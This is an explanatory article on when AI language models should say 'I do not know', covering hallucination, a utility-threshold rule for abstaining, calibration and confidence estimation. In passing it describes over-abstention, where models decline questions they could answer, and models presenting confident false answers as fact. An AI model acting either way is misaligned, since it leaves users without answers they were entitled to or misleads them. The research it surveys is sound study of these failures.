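# Saying "I do not know": abstention as a middle level of utility for AI systems

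## What it means for an AI system to know that it does not know

In artificial intelligence, abstention means declining to answer a question because the system lacks the knowledge, or because the question has no determinable answer. A system usually abstains by saying something like "I do not know". Most research on abstention concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can write confidently about subjects on which they have no reliable information. Researchers call a plausible false statement presented as fact a hallucination.

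In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and told it to give a date only if it knew. The model could give the right date, give a wrong date, or say it did not know. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

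A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. To write, it picks one of these, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities always add up to one, so the model always has a next word to offer, whether or not its training data held the relevant fact. When a question asks for a date, "I do not know" is only one possible continuation alongside all the possible dates. Kalai and colleagues argue that the resulting errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of human text, and that a system that composed whole documents at once would make them too.

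Fluency is poor evidence of knowledge because models learn spelling and style more easily than arbitrary facts. Spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times, so a model learns them almost perfectly. No pattern connects a person's name with a birthday, so a model can only guess unless it has met the fact often enough to retain it. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound on errors from this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is from 2001. All three gave plausible computer science titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, but none of the titles or dates was correct.

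A model does not contain a list of stored facts that can be checked. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that engineers do not program a model's knowledge into it. Training produces strategies spread over billions of computations, which the developers cannot readily interpret. Whether a model "knows" something is therefore usually a question about its behaviour.

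### The four knowledge quadrants

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sorts an assistant's behaviour into a two-by-two grid, according to whether the assistant has the answer and whether it acts as though it does.

| Quadrant | Has the answer? | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Yes | Answers correctly | Names the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played its first gig |
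| Known unknown | No | Declines | Replies that it does not know Kalai's birthday |
| Unknown known | Yes | Declines | Professes ignorance about Oasis, though it names the Boardwalk whenever it does answer |
| Unknown unknown | No | Answers wrongly | Gives 15 June as Kalai's birthday |

Honest abstention is meant to turn unknown unknowns into known unknowns. The model stops presenting guesses as facts, but it learns no new facts. Training a model to abstain can also lead to over-abstention, where the model declines questions it could have answered, as happened with some of the training methods that Cheng and colleagues tried.

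Filling in the grid requires a criterion for when a model knows an answer. Cheng and colleagues had the model answer each question from a large trivia collection ten times and, in their main setting, counted the answer as known only if all ten responses were correct. Under this strict criterion, a model that gets a question right nine times in ten is treated as not knowing the answer, so declining counts as a success. The scheme is lenient when the model does answer, since any correct answer counts as a known known, even a lucky guess.

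A model that says "I do not know" has not necessarily recognised a gap in its knowledge. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment that added an "Unknown" option to questions that models had previously answered without one. One model chose it for 42.4% of a set of formal logic problems but only 0.2% of a set of school science questions. After replacing "Unknown" with a synonym or a random word, the researchers concluded that the presence of an extra option triggered the behaviour more than its meaning did. Abstentions reflect self-knowledge only if they track the questions that the model would get wrong.

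Interpretability research suggests how that tracking can fail. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes an experiment in which Claude was asked about an invented person called Michael Batkin. It at first declined to answer, as it did by default for unfamiliar questions. When the researchers artificially activated internal signals of familiarity, the model began to hallucinate. It had learned nothing new about Batkin, but a false sense of recognition had turned a known unknown into an unknown unknown.

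Unknown knowns may be more common than they sound. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, open their chapter on large language models with Agatha Christie's remark that we know much more "than we know we know". Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured something similar using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25–33% of them without writing out their reasoning before answering.

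Under the behavioural rule, a fact that a model has encoded but still gets wrong is an unknown unknown rather than one of the grid's unknown knowns. Teaching the model to say "I do not know" would make it more honest, but reasoning before answering might let it recover the fact, as it did for 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

### Four reasons for abstaining

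The simplest reason for a model to abstain is that it lacks a fact that someone has. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, gives the example of asking for the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, a German director about whom a model may have seen little text. The fact may also be in an archive that was never included in the training data. Asking a different model is of limited help, because models tend to lack the same facts. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), every model tested lacked the answers to 67–93% of the questions, depending on the language. For any two model families, the questions that both failed made up 75–91% of those that either failed. Reasoning hardly helped, since at least 98.8% of the reasoning text spent on unknown facts led to a wrong answer. This is hard to reconcile with the near-complete encoding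 of facts that Calderon and colleagues report. The difference is most likely due to the choice of facts, since Wikipedia is a staple of training data and much of the world's detail never appears there.

Other questions, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050 or whether an unproved conjecture is true, have no known answer. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) formally distinguishes this universal ignorance from the ignorance of a particular model. It represents a piece of knowledge as the set of question-and-answer pairs that would express it. If the set is empty, nobody has the knowledge. If the set has members but the model gives none of the correct answers a probability above some threshold, the ignorance is specific to that model.

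Sometimes a system cannot answer because the question is flawed. It may lack necessary information, as with "What causes the symptoms?" when no symptoms have been described. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025), a large test of abstention, includes the case of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight. A question may also rest on a false premise, as when someone asks what year Napoleon became king of England. A bare "I do not know" is a weak reply to any of these questions. It is more useful to ask for the dog's weight, or to explain that Napoleon was never king of England.

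The last reason is time. A model's training data end at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so the model cannot have learned from them about anything later. This gap is hard to detect because the model often has an answer that used to be right. It may name a former office-holder ten times out of ten, and a test based on consistency would then count the answer as a known known. The model's information may also be older than the cutoff suggests. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* cites evidence that Llama 2, with training data running to 2022, tended to answer from earlier years such as 2019.

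The four reasons overlap, and other researchers use different categories. von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, gave up on mutually exclusive categories because one can nearly always construct a request that belongs to several at once. *AbstentionBench* adds subjective questions, where the right answer depends on the answerer's viewpoint. But the reasons are worth separating because they call for different next steps. A search engine can supply a missing or recent fact, only the user can clarify an ambiguous question, and a question about transport in 2050 can only be answered by waiting.

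### Abstention and safety refusal

A chatbot may decline to help for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Suppose someone asks how to find a certain person's phone number. If the person is fictional, there is no number to know. If the person is real and private, the system may be able to help but should not, because of the harm that could result. Declining in the second case is a safety refusal, which applies regardless of what the system knows.

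Wen and colleagues treat both as abstention and distinguish them by perspective. The query perspective concerns whether the question is answerable, the model perspective whether this model is likely to answer it correctly, and the human-values perspective whether answering would compromise safety, privacy or fairness. In their notation, a(x) scores the answerability of a question x, c(x, y) scores the model's confidence in a proposed answer y, and h(x, y) scores how well the question and answer accord with human values. Each score runs from 0 to 1. The system declines outright if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, a rule chosen by the designer combines the three scores, and the result may be a partial abstention, such as an answer with a warning.

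In these terms, abstention in the narrow sense depends on a and c, and safety refusal depends on h. A single combined score hides which of them was low. This matters because better knowledge removes the reason to abstain on a harmless question, but it does not weaken the reason for a safety refusal. It may even strengthen that reason, since accurate instructions for causing harm are worse than muddled ones.

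von Recum and colleagues draw much the same line between what a model "cannot" do and what it "should not" do, although their "cannot" also takes in missing abilities, such as a text-only model's inability to draw. A text-only model asked for a graphic image has grounds of both kinds for declining.

Inside a model, refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety are related. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline for safety, and a harmless, answerable twin of each. They recorded the model's internal activity on every prompt and measured how it shifted between each refused prompt and its twin. The two shifts pointed in similar directions, with a peak similarity of about 0.70 to 0.79 on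 a scale where 1 means identical. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from this activity also detected knowledge-based ones with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge-based refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Signals specific to one type of refusal emerged mainly in the later layers.

The study covered three fairly small models and a further-trained version of each. It kept only prompts on which all six behaved as intended, so it provides little evidence about borderline requests. It does give developers a reason not to treat safety refusal and knowledge-based refusal as independent. When the researchers trained a model in safety refusal first and knowledge-based refusal second, its general ability and factual accuracy fell substantially. Reversing the order largely avoided these losses.

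### Policy, utility, calibration and coverage

We can judge when abstaining is the better choice by comparing the utility of different policies. A policy is a rule that maps each situation or question to what the system does or says, such as "give a date if it is at least 90% likely to be right, and otherwise say 'I do not know'". Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Someone planning a birthday party might assign 1 to the right date, 0 to "I do not know" and −2 to a wrong date.

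Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Coverage is the share of questions the system attempts, so a model that answers 80 of 100 questions and declines the rest has 80% coverage.

Neither calibration nor coverage amounts to knowledge. A model that gave every day of the year an equal chance of being Kalai's birthday would be perfectly calibrated but useless. If a model always said "I do not know", it would never state a falsehood, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but its coverage would be zero. The true policy gives the correct answer, the false policy presents a wrong answer as correct, and the conservative policy says "I do not know". The conservative policy's utility lies between those of the other two.

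## The three-level ordering and the threshold it implies

With U standing for utility, the ordering is:

U(true) > U(conservative) > U(false)

A correct answer gives the user what they asked for. "I do not know" doesn't, but it lets them know to look elsewhere. A wrong answer that sounds right is worse, because someone who believes it has no reason to keep looking. For example, a party planner who is wrongly told "15 June" books a room for the wrong day, when they could have phoned a relative of the guest of honour if the answer had been "I do not know".

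A system that is unsure must choose whether to answer without knowing if its answer would be right. Answering is therefore a gamble between the best outcome, a right answer, and the worst, a wrong one, while abstaining guarantees the outcome in between.

A system that cannot abstain has to risk a wrong answer on every question. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites a 2024 theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that reason consistently, meaning they give the same answer when someone rewords a problem. On broad classes of problems, such a system must hallucinate infinitely often unless it can say "I don't know", at least implicitly.

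### From a ranking to a threshold

The ranking alone does not determine when a system should answer, because that also depends on the distances between the levels. Suppose a system has an even chance of being right, and that a right answer is worth 1 and abstaining 0. If a wrong answer is worth −0.1, answering has an expected utility of 0.45 and beats abstaining. If a wrong answer is instead worth −9, the ranking is unchanged, but answering has an expected utility of −4 and the system should abstain.

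To find the rule, let p be the probability that the system's answer is right. The expected utility of answering is

p × U(true) + (1 − p) × U(false)

and the system should answer when this exceeds U(conservative). Rearranging gives

p > [U(conservative) − U(false)] / [U(true) − U(false)]

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. Its numerator is the gain in utility from abstaining instead of being wrong, and its denominator is the difference in utility between being right and being wrong. Because the utility of abstaining lies strictly between the other two, the threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1.

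The formula is simpler if a right answer is worth 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −k, where k is the penalty for an error. The threshold is then k/(1 + k). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, 3 gives 75% and 9 gives 90%. The party planner who assigned −2 to a wrong date should want an answer only if it is more than 67% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues instead start from a threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), as part of a proposal to state confidence targets in benchmarks. Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.

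Adding the same amount to all three utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) uses a scale on which a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t, the threshold, and a wrong answer earns 0. At a threshold of 75%, "I do not know" earns 0.75. This scale leads to the same decisions as one on which a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3.

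The derivation also shows how much utility a bad decision loses. The expected gain from answering instead of abstaining is the distance between U(true) and U(false), multiplied by the difference between p and the threshold. With a penalty of 3, that distance is 4. Answering at 74% confidence, just below the threshold, loses only 0.04 on average, but answering at 20% loses 2.2. A system therefore loses little by slightly misjudging its confidence near the threshold, as long as it abstains when its chance of being right is very low.

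*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) sets the middle level differently. It concerns choices between two options, such as treating or not treating a patient, and values abstention as a random guess plus a small bonus. With two options, a random guess is worth the midpoint between right and wrong, so the threshold is slightly above 50%. The method would carry over poorly to birthdays, because the number of possible answers is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong one does. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so with a small enough bonus a model would answer at 1% confidence.

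### A hundred questions

Suppose a system faces 100 questions. Sixty are on familiar subjects, and the system has a 90% chance of getting each of these right. The other 40 are on obscure subjects, where its chance is 20%. If it answers everything, it can expect 62 right answers (54 familiar and 8 obscure) and 38 wrong ones. If it answers only the familiar questions, it can expect 54 right answers, 6 wrong answers and 40 abstentions.

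| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62 | 24 | −52 |
| Answer familiar questions only | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 | 48 | 36 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer familiar questions only, but with a 70% chance on each | 42 | 18 | 40 | 42 | 24 | −12 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, answering everything scores highest, because the eight lucky guesses on obscure questions add points and the wrong guesses subtract none. With a penalty of 1, the 32 wrong guesses outweigh the eight lucky ones, and the selective policy scores twice as much as answering everything. With a penalty of 3, answering everything is far worse than staying silent.

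Answering the obscure questions adds 8 − 32k to the score, so they are worth answering only if k is below 0.25. Answering the familiar questions adds 54 − 6k, so they are worth answering until k reaches 9. Above 9, the best policy is to abstain on all 100 questions.

A system has to compare its chance of being right on each question with the threshold, because its average accuracy is a misleading guide to when it should answer. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%. A system that answers everything and is right 62% of the time is well above the threshold on average, but it still loses half the score it could have had by abstaining on the questions that fall below it.

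The last row of the table shows how unknown unknowns lower the score. The system estimates that it has a 90% chance of being right on each familiar question, but its real chance is 70%. With a penalty of 3 it should abstain on these questions, since 70% is below the threshold of 75%. It answers anyway and gets 18 wrong instead of the predicted 6. Its score is −12, so it would have done better by never answering. The same overconfidence does less damage with a penalty of 1, because 70% and 90% are both above the threshold and answering is the right decision either way.

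Underconfidence also loses points, because the system abstains too often. If its real chance on the obscure questions were 80%, abstaining on all 40 would forgo 8 points on average with a penalty of 3, and 24 points with a penalty of 1.

Abstaining more often does not help if the abstentions fall on the wrong cases. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) compares methods for deciding which software tool an AI agent should use, if any. The "direct" method acted in 73% of cases and succeeded in 58%. A conservative variant acted in 44% and succeeded in 38%. Its utility was 0.34, compared with 0.51 for the direct method, and 0.62% of its outcomes were unsafe, compared with 0.50%. An idealised method with perfect information also abstained more than the direct method, but only where acting would have failed. It acted in 61% of cases, succeeded every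 time and reached a utility of 0.58.

### Whether models apply the threshold

A model can lose utility because it misjudges its chance of being right, or because it judges this well but then makes the wrong decision about whether to answer. Moon tried to separate the two in four small open models, each saved at three stages of training. The 12 versions answered 1,000 short factual questions under a stated threshold of 75%. All scored worse than they would have by always abstaining, averaging between −1.08 and −0.23 per question on the scale where a wrong answer scores −3.

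Much of this was ignorance, since the models got only 35–61% of the questions right when Moon told them never to abstain. In a further test, Moon therefore gave the models a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On Moon's measure of responsiveness, a model that followed the threshold exactly would score 1 and one that ignored it would score 0. The average was 0.037, so the models hardly used the threshold even when they were given the probability.

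These were small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon notes that four frontier models in a case study by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also finds a gap between confidence and decisions. As the penalty for errors rose, the models still rarely abstained, and their utility collapsed. Telling them to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. When the researchers instead made the decision for the models by applying the threshold to their stated confidence, utility improved on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models failed to use in their own decisions.

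*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how training can reward truth more than falsehood and still fail to instil the ordering. Its model has no middle level, only a truthful response and a fluent falsehood. Suppose evaluators reward the truthful response 80% of the time and the falsehood 60% of the time. A learner that tracked the two rates separately would choose the truthful response.

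Xu and colleagues instead assume a learner that confuses fluency with accuracy and places both on a single scale, so raising its estimate of how often falsehoods are rewarded lowers its estimate for truth. If this learner starts by giving fluent falsehoods, it sees them succeed 60% of the time and infers that the truth would succeed only 40% of the time, so it has no reason to switch. If it starts with the truth, it sees an 80% success rate and stays truthful. To prevent the learner from settling on falsehoods, evaluators must reward truth more than half of the time and falsehood less than half of the time.

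Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models matched their predictions. The result depends heavily on the assumed confusion, and it is still unclear how closely a real model's training resembles it. But the mathematics shows that a designer can rank the outcomes correctly and still train a system that acts on a different ranking.

### Chow's reject option

The threshold is much older than language models. Moon credits it to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 work on pattern recognition gave an optimal rule for when a machine should reject an input instead of classifying it. A machine that reads handwritten characters, for example, might pass an illegible one to a clerk.

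Chow's rule assigns a loss of 0 to a correct classification, 1 to an error and d to a rejection. The machine should reject an input when the chance of misclassifying it is greater than d. If d is 0.25, the machine should accept inputs it is at least 75% likely to classify correctly, which is the same threshold that a penalty of 3 for wrong answers sets for a chatbot.

At a rejection cost of 0.25, inputs on the borderline of rejection have a 25% chance of error. Rejecting 100 more of them would avoid about 25 errors and lose about 75 correct classifications. A designer who would not accept that exchange has set the rejection cost too low.

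The rule is optimal only if the machine's probabilities are accurate. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to abstain, which helps show where this condition is likely to fail. Its main example is a program that classifies tumours as malignant or benign from measurements such as the size of the cell nuclei. Ambiguity abstention applies when a tumour's measurements are found in both malignant and benign cases. The program may then estimate the chance of malignancy at about 50%, and the threshold works as intended. Outlier abstention applies when the tumour is unlike anything in the training data. The program may still report 95% confidence, but that number has no good basis, so comparing it with a threshold offers little protection.

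*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) models this second danger mathematically. An agent has a policy that works well in familiar situations and unpredictably elsewhere. Abstaining always yields a utility of 0, while following the policy yields at most 1 and can lose any amount. As the possible loss k grows, the threshold k/(1 + k) approaches 100%, so the agent should act only when it has strong evidence that the situation is familiar enough. If every situation is far from familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would be better than abstaining.

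### Suspended judgement in philosophy

Philosophers discuss a similar middle option for beliefs. Someone considering whether a statement is true may believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgement. Schuster describes suspended judgement as a neutral stance towards the question and argues that some designs for abstaining classifiers meet its criteria better than others.

William James argued in the 1896 essay "The Will to Believe" that seeking truth and avoiding error are separate aims. A person could avoid all error by believing nothing, or hold every true belief by believing everything. Most people want something in between, and the penalty k expresses how heavily they weigh error against truth. James was replying to W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought Clifford feared error too much.

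Isaac Levi developed the idea into a decision theory in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). On Levi's account, a person who suspends judgement accepts only that one of the possible answers is correct. That claim is certain to be true but gives no information, so it ranks below a correct specific answer and above an error. How much risk of error a person should take to get an informative answer depends on how cautious they are.

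Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst have since derived thresholds for belief in much the same way as the threshold for answering. If a true belief is worth R, a false belief is worth −W and suspending judgement is worth 0, then believing a statement has positive expected value when its probability is above W/(R + W). Setting R to 1 and W to k gives k/(1 + k) again. Dorst starts from degrees of confidence and explains why a person who has them would also have plain beliefs, while Easwaran takes plain beliefs as basic and explains degrees of confidence in terms of them.

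The parallel between beliefs and chatbot answers is imperfect. A threshold below 50% would allow someone to believe both a statement and its denial, so for beliefs k should be at least 1. A chatbot that gives one answer does not face this problem, and may reasonably offer an answer with a 30% chance of being right if errors do little enough harm. In addition, the philosophers were valuing beliefs for their accuracy, but someone may act on a chatbot's answer, so its utility has to include the consequences.

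### Where the ordering comes under strain

The ordering is compatible with guessing in emergencies, the most obvious challenge to it, because it requires only that silence be better than an answer that is definitely wrong. Suppose someone in a burning building asks which of two staircases is clear, and the system is only 50% sure. Silence seems worse than a fair guess here. If naming the clear staircase is worth 1, naming the blocked one −10 and saying nothing −8, the threshold is 2/11, or about 18%, so the system should answer.

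*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in its formula. It assigns a penalty C to declining a question that the system could have answered, since the user may then have to contact customer support or try another system. If the penalty for an error is L, the system should answer when p is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). With L = 5, the threshold is 83% if C = 0 and 50% if C = 2.

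The ordering fails if silence is worse than an error. The formula then gives a threshold below zero, so the system should answer however unsure it is. James called a choice forced when there is no way to avoid making it, and in such cases silence is not neutral.

One reply is that a system can be conservative without staying silent. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) recommends doing nothing only where that is safe, and otherwise asking humans for help or choosing an alternative that is acceptable on any reasonable interpretation. In the burning building, the system might say that it does not know which staircase is clear and explain how to check a door for heat. If no such fallback exists, the system should give its best guess and say that it is a guess.

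The ranking of a correct answer above a refusal also fails when a question has no answer. Napoleon never became king of England, so the best response to someone who asks what year he did is to decline and explain why. Lei and colleagues therefore give such a refusal the same utility as a correct answer. Declining is the true policy here, so the conservative policy does not rank above it. Uncertainty over whether a question has an answer should therefore make a system slightly more cautious. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an error scores −3, and refusing an answerable question scores 0. Under their utilities, a 10% chance that the question is unanswerable then raises the threshold for answering from 75% to 77.5%.

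Some errors seem no worse than abstaining. A wrong guess in a pub quiz loses nothing compared with a blank, and a short story consists largely of false statements. Kalai and colleagues make an exception for fiction in their account of what training should prevent. The error to prevent is presenting a wrong answer as if it were right, which neither a storyteller nor someone offering a guess does. If a user wants a confident answer and loses nothing when it is wrong, a wrong answer ranks equal to abstention and the system should always answer.

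Such cases may be rarer than they look. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing quiz answers has reason to doubt its answers about medicine, and a penalty calculated separately for each question leaves out this loss of trust. It would be reasonable to set k a little above zero even for trivia, though the exact value is hard to determine.

True answers can also mislead. Suppose a lorry driver asks whether a bridge is open, and the system correctly says yes but does not mention that the bridge is closed to heavy vehicles. The driver would have been better off with "I do not know". *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a paper on designing AI agents that remain under human control, acknowledges that its own requirement for truthful messages has this limitation, because a truthful message can omit something crucial that the human cannot see.

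The natural solution is to assign utility according to what the answer leads the user to believe. The reply to the lorry driver then ranks lowest, even though it is literally correct. This preserves the ordering but makes the levels harder to measure. A benchmark can check a date against a list, but judging whether an answer misleads someone requires knowing who asked and why.

Hedged and partial answers do not fit neatly into three levels. Kalai and colleagues contrast a specific bluff about a birthday, "September 30", with "Sometime in autumn". Suppose that a system is 30% sure of the date and 95% sure of the season. If the penalty for a wrong date is 3, giving the date has an expected utility of −1.8. If the right season is worth 0.3 and the wrong one −1, naming the season has an expected utility of about 0.24, which is better than both giving the date and abstaining. The system can therefore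 treat partial answers as further options and choose the one with the highest expected utility. A correct vague answer must be worth less than a correct precise one, as in Levi's theory. Otherwise the system could do well with answers too vague to be wrong, such as "some time between January and December".

Statisticians score stated probabilities with proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best average score when they report what they believe. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) uses such rules to score written statements, and treats "I don't know" as reporting the probability one would assign before learning anything. Under one common rule, the score is 1 minus the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who is certain scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For a statement that starts out equally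 likely to be true or false, "I don't know" counts as 50% and scores 0.75 either way.

This is Moon's scale at a threshold of 75%, so the rule implies a penalty of 3 for anyone whose only options are certainty and "I don't know". A hedge such as "70% likely" scores 0.91 if the statement is true and 0.51 if it is false. A hedged answer can therefore earn more or less than abstention depending on whether the statement is true, so it does not occupy a fixed fourth level.

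The last difficulty is that the same wrong answer can harm some users more than others. A wrong drug dose may be a minor embarrassment for a novelist but a disaster for a nurse. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms, because these depend on the problem, the application and the users.

Lei and colleagues attempt part of this by giving each of 15,000 benchmark questions its own error penalty. Language models compared four questions at a time and picked the ones where failure would have the most and least serious consequences. The researchers turned these choices into a numerical scale and checked a selection against human judgements.

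The penalties for errors changed how the models compared. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, against 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini declined 92% of the questions it should have declined, against 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had the higher overall utility score, 0.82 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Sol's readiness to answer raised its score in subjects where the penalties were small and lowered it where they were large. Half of the benchmark is questions a model should decline, probably a much larger share than in everyday use, so the comparison favours cautious models. The penalties also depend on the question and not on who asks it, so they would be the same for the novelist and the nurse.

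An alternative is for the system to state its confidence and let users apply their own thresholds. Moon notes that proper scoring rules are, in essence, mixtures of the three-level scores at different thresholds. To see why this encourages honesty, suppose that users' thresholds range evenly from 0 to 1, and that each user accepts an answer if its stated probability, q, is above their threshold. On Moon's scale, the average score across users is

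qy + (1 − q²)/2

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer's real chance of being right is p, the expected score is qp + (1 − q²)/2, which is highest when q equals p. A system that does not know its users' costs therefore serves them best, on average, by stating its actual chance of being right.

This solution depends on calibration. If a system states 90% confidence in answers that are right only 70% of the time, every user with a threshold between 70% and 90% will accept answers they should have ignored.

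## How a model can estimate whether it knows the answer

To apply the threshold rule, designers need p, the probability that the system's answer is right. A language model doesn't provide this number directly, so they have to estimate it from evidence such as the probabilities the model assigns to its words, its stated confidence, how much its answers vary across repeated attempts at the same question, or its internal activity.

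A useful estimate has to be calibrated and higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system that gets 62 questions in 100 right and states 62% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which 38 answers are wrong. Researchers therefore report two measures. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. A group with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 20 percentage points. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when the scores are no better than chance and 1 when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

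### Token probabilities

The estimate that takes the least computation uses the probabilities that the model already computes for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains. If a model writes "3 July" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the answer has a probability of 0.3.

The probability a model assigns to its answer is the probability of a particular wording, which can be much lower than the model's confidence in the claim. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that the same answer can appear as "Washington" or as "George Washington, the first US president", and the model divides its probability between them. Long answers also score lower than short ones, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number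 below 1. Adjusting for length helps with this but not with the split between wordings.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic avoided both problems by giving the model lettered options, so that each possible answer was a single token. With these options, their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the model chose that option too rarely. The model was evidently better at ranking the given answers than at recognising that none of them was right, which is the skill abstention depends on.

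### Asking the model how sure it is

A designer can also ask the model to judge its own answer. In a method called P(True), Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "True" was the estimate. Without worked examples in the prompt, the estimates were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding examples improved them, and so did showing the model several of its own attempts. For instance, when the model had to judge "James Monroe" as the third US president, the prompt also included its other attempts, two of which were Thomas Jefferson.

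Another option is to ask the model for the percentage chance that it is right, which works even when the provider does not reveal token probabilities. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. Each model gave one percentage before attempting a question and another for its finished answer. Native speakers of Marathi, a language of western India, also wrote 201 questions about local events covered by Marathi news outlets.

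| Model and subject | Calibration error before answering (points) | Calibration error after (points) | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 19.5 | 19.4 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 38.1 | 31.5 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 48.3 | 28.6 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, local Marathi questions | 42.1 | 28.7 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 7.1 | 7.7 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
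| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 18.8 | 10.8 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 34.1 | 47.2 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, local Marathi questions | 37.8 | 25.5 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Confidence was usually more accurate once the model had an answer to judge. In mathematics, Claude's estimates before answering were no better than chance at separating the problems it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its estimates afterward were fairly good. The exception was logic, where Claude's calibration got worse after it wrote out a solution. Kale capped responses at 450 tokens, which may have cut off some longer solutions, so the mathematics and logic figures may be worse than they would be in ordinary use.

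*CALIBER* (2026) argues that the two percentages measure different things. Before reasoning, a model can only estimate how likely it is to answer the question correctly, while after reasoning it can estimate how likely a particular answer is to be correct. The first estimate is useful for deciding whether to search the web before answering, and the second for deciding whether to show the answer or abstain.

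According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models without calibration training also state only a few different percentages, and these separate right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' token probabilities do. If a model only states 90% or 95%, thresholds of 50% and 75% lead to the same decisions.

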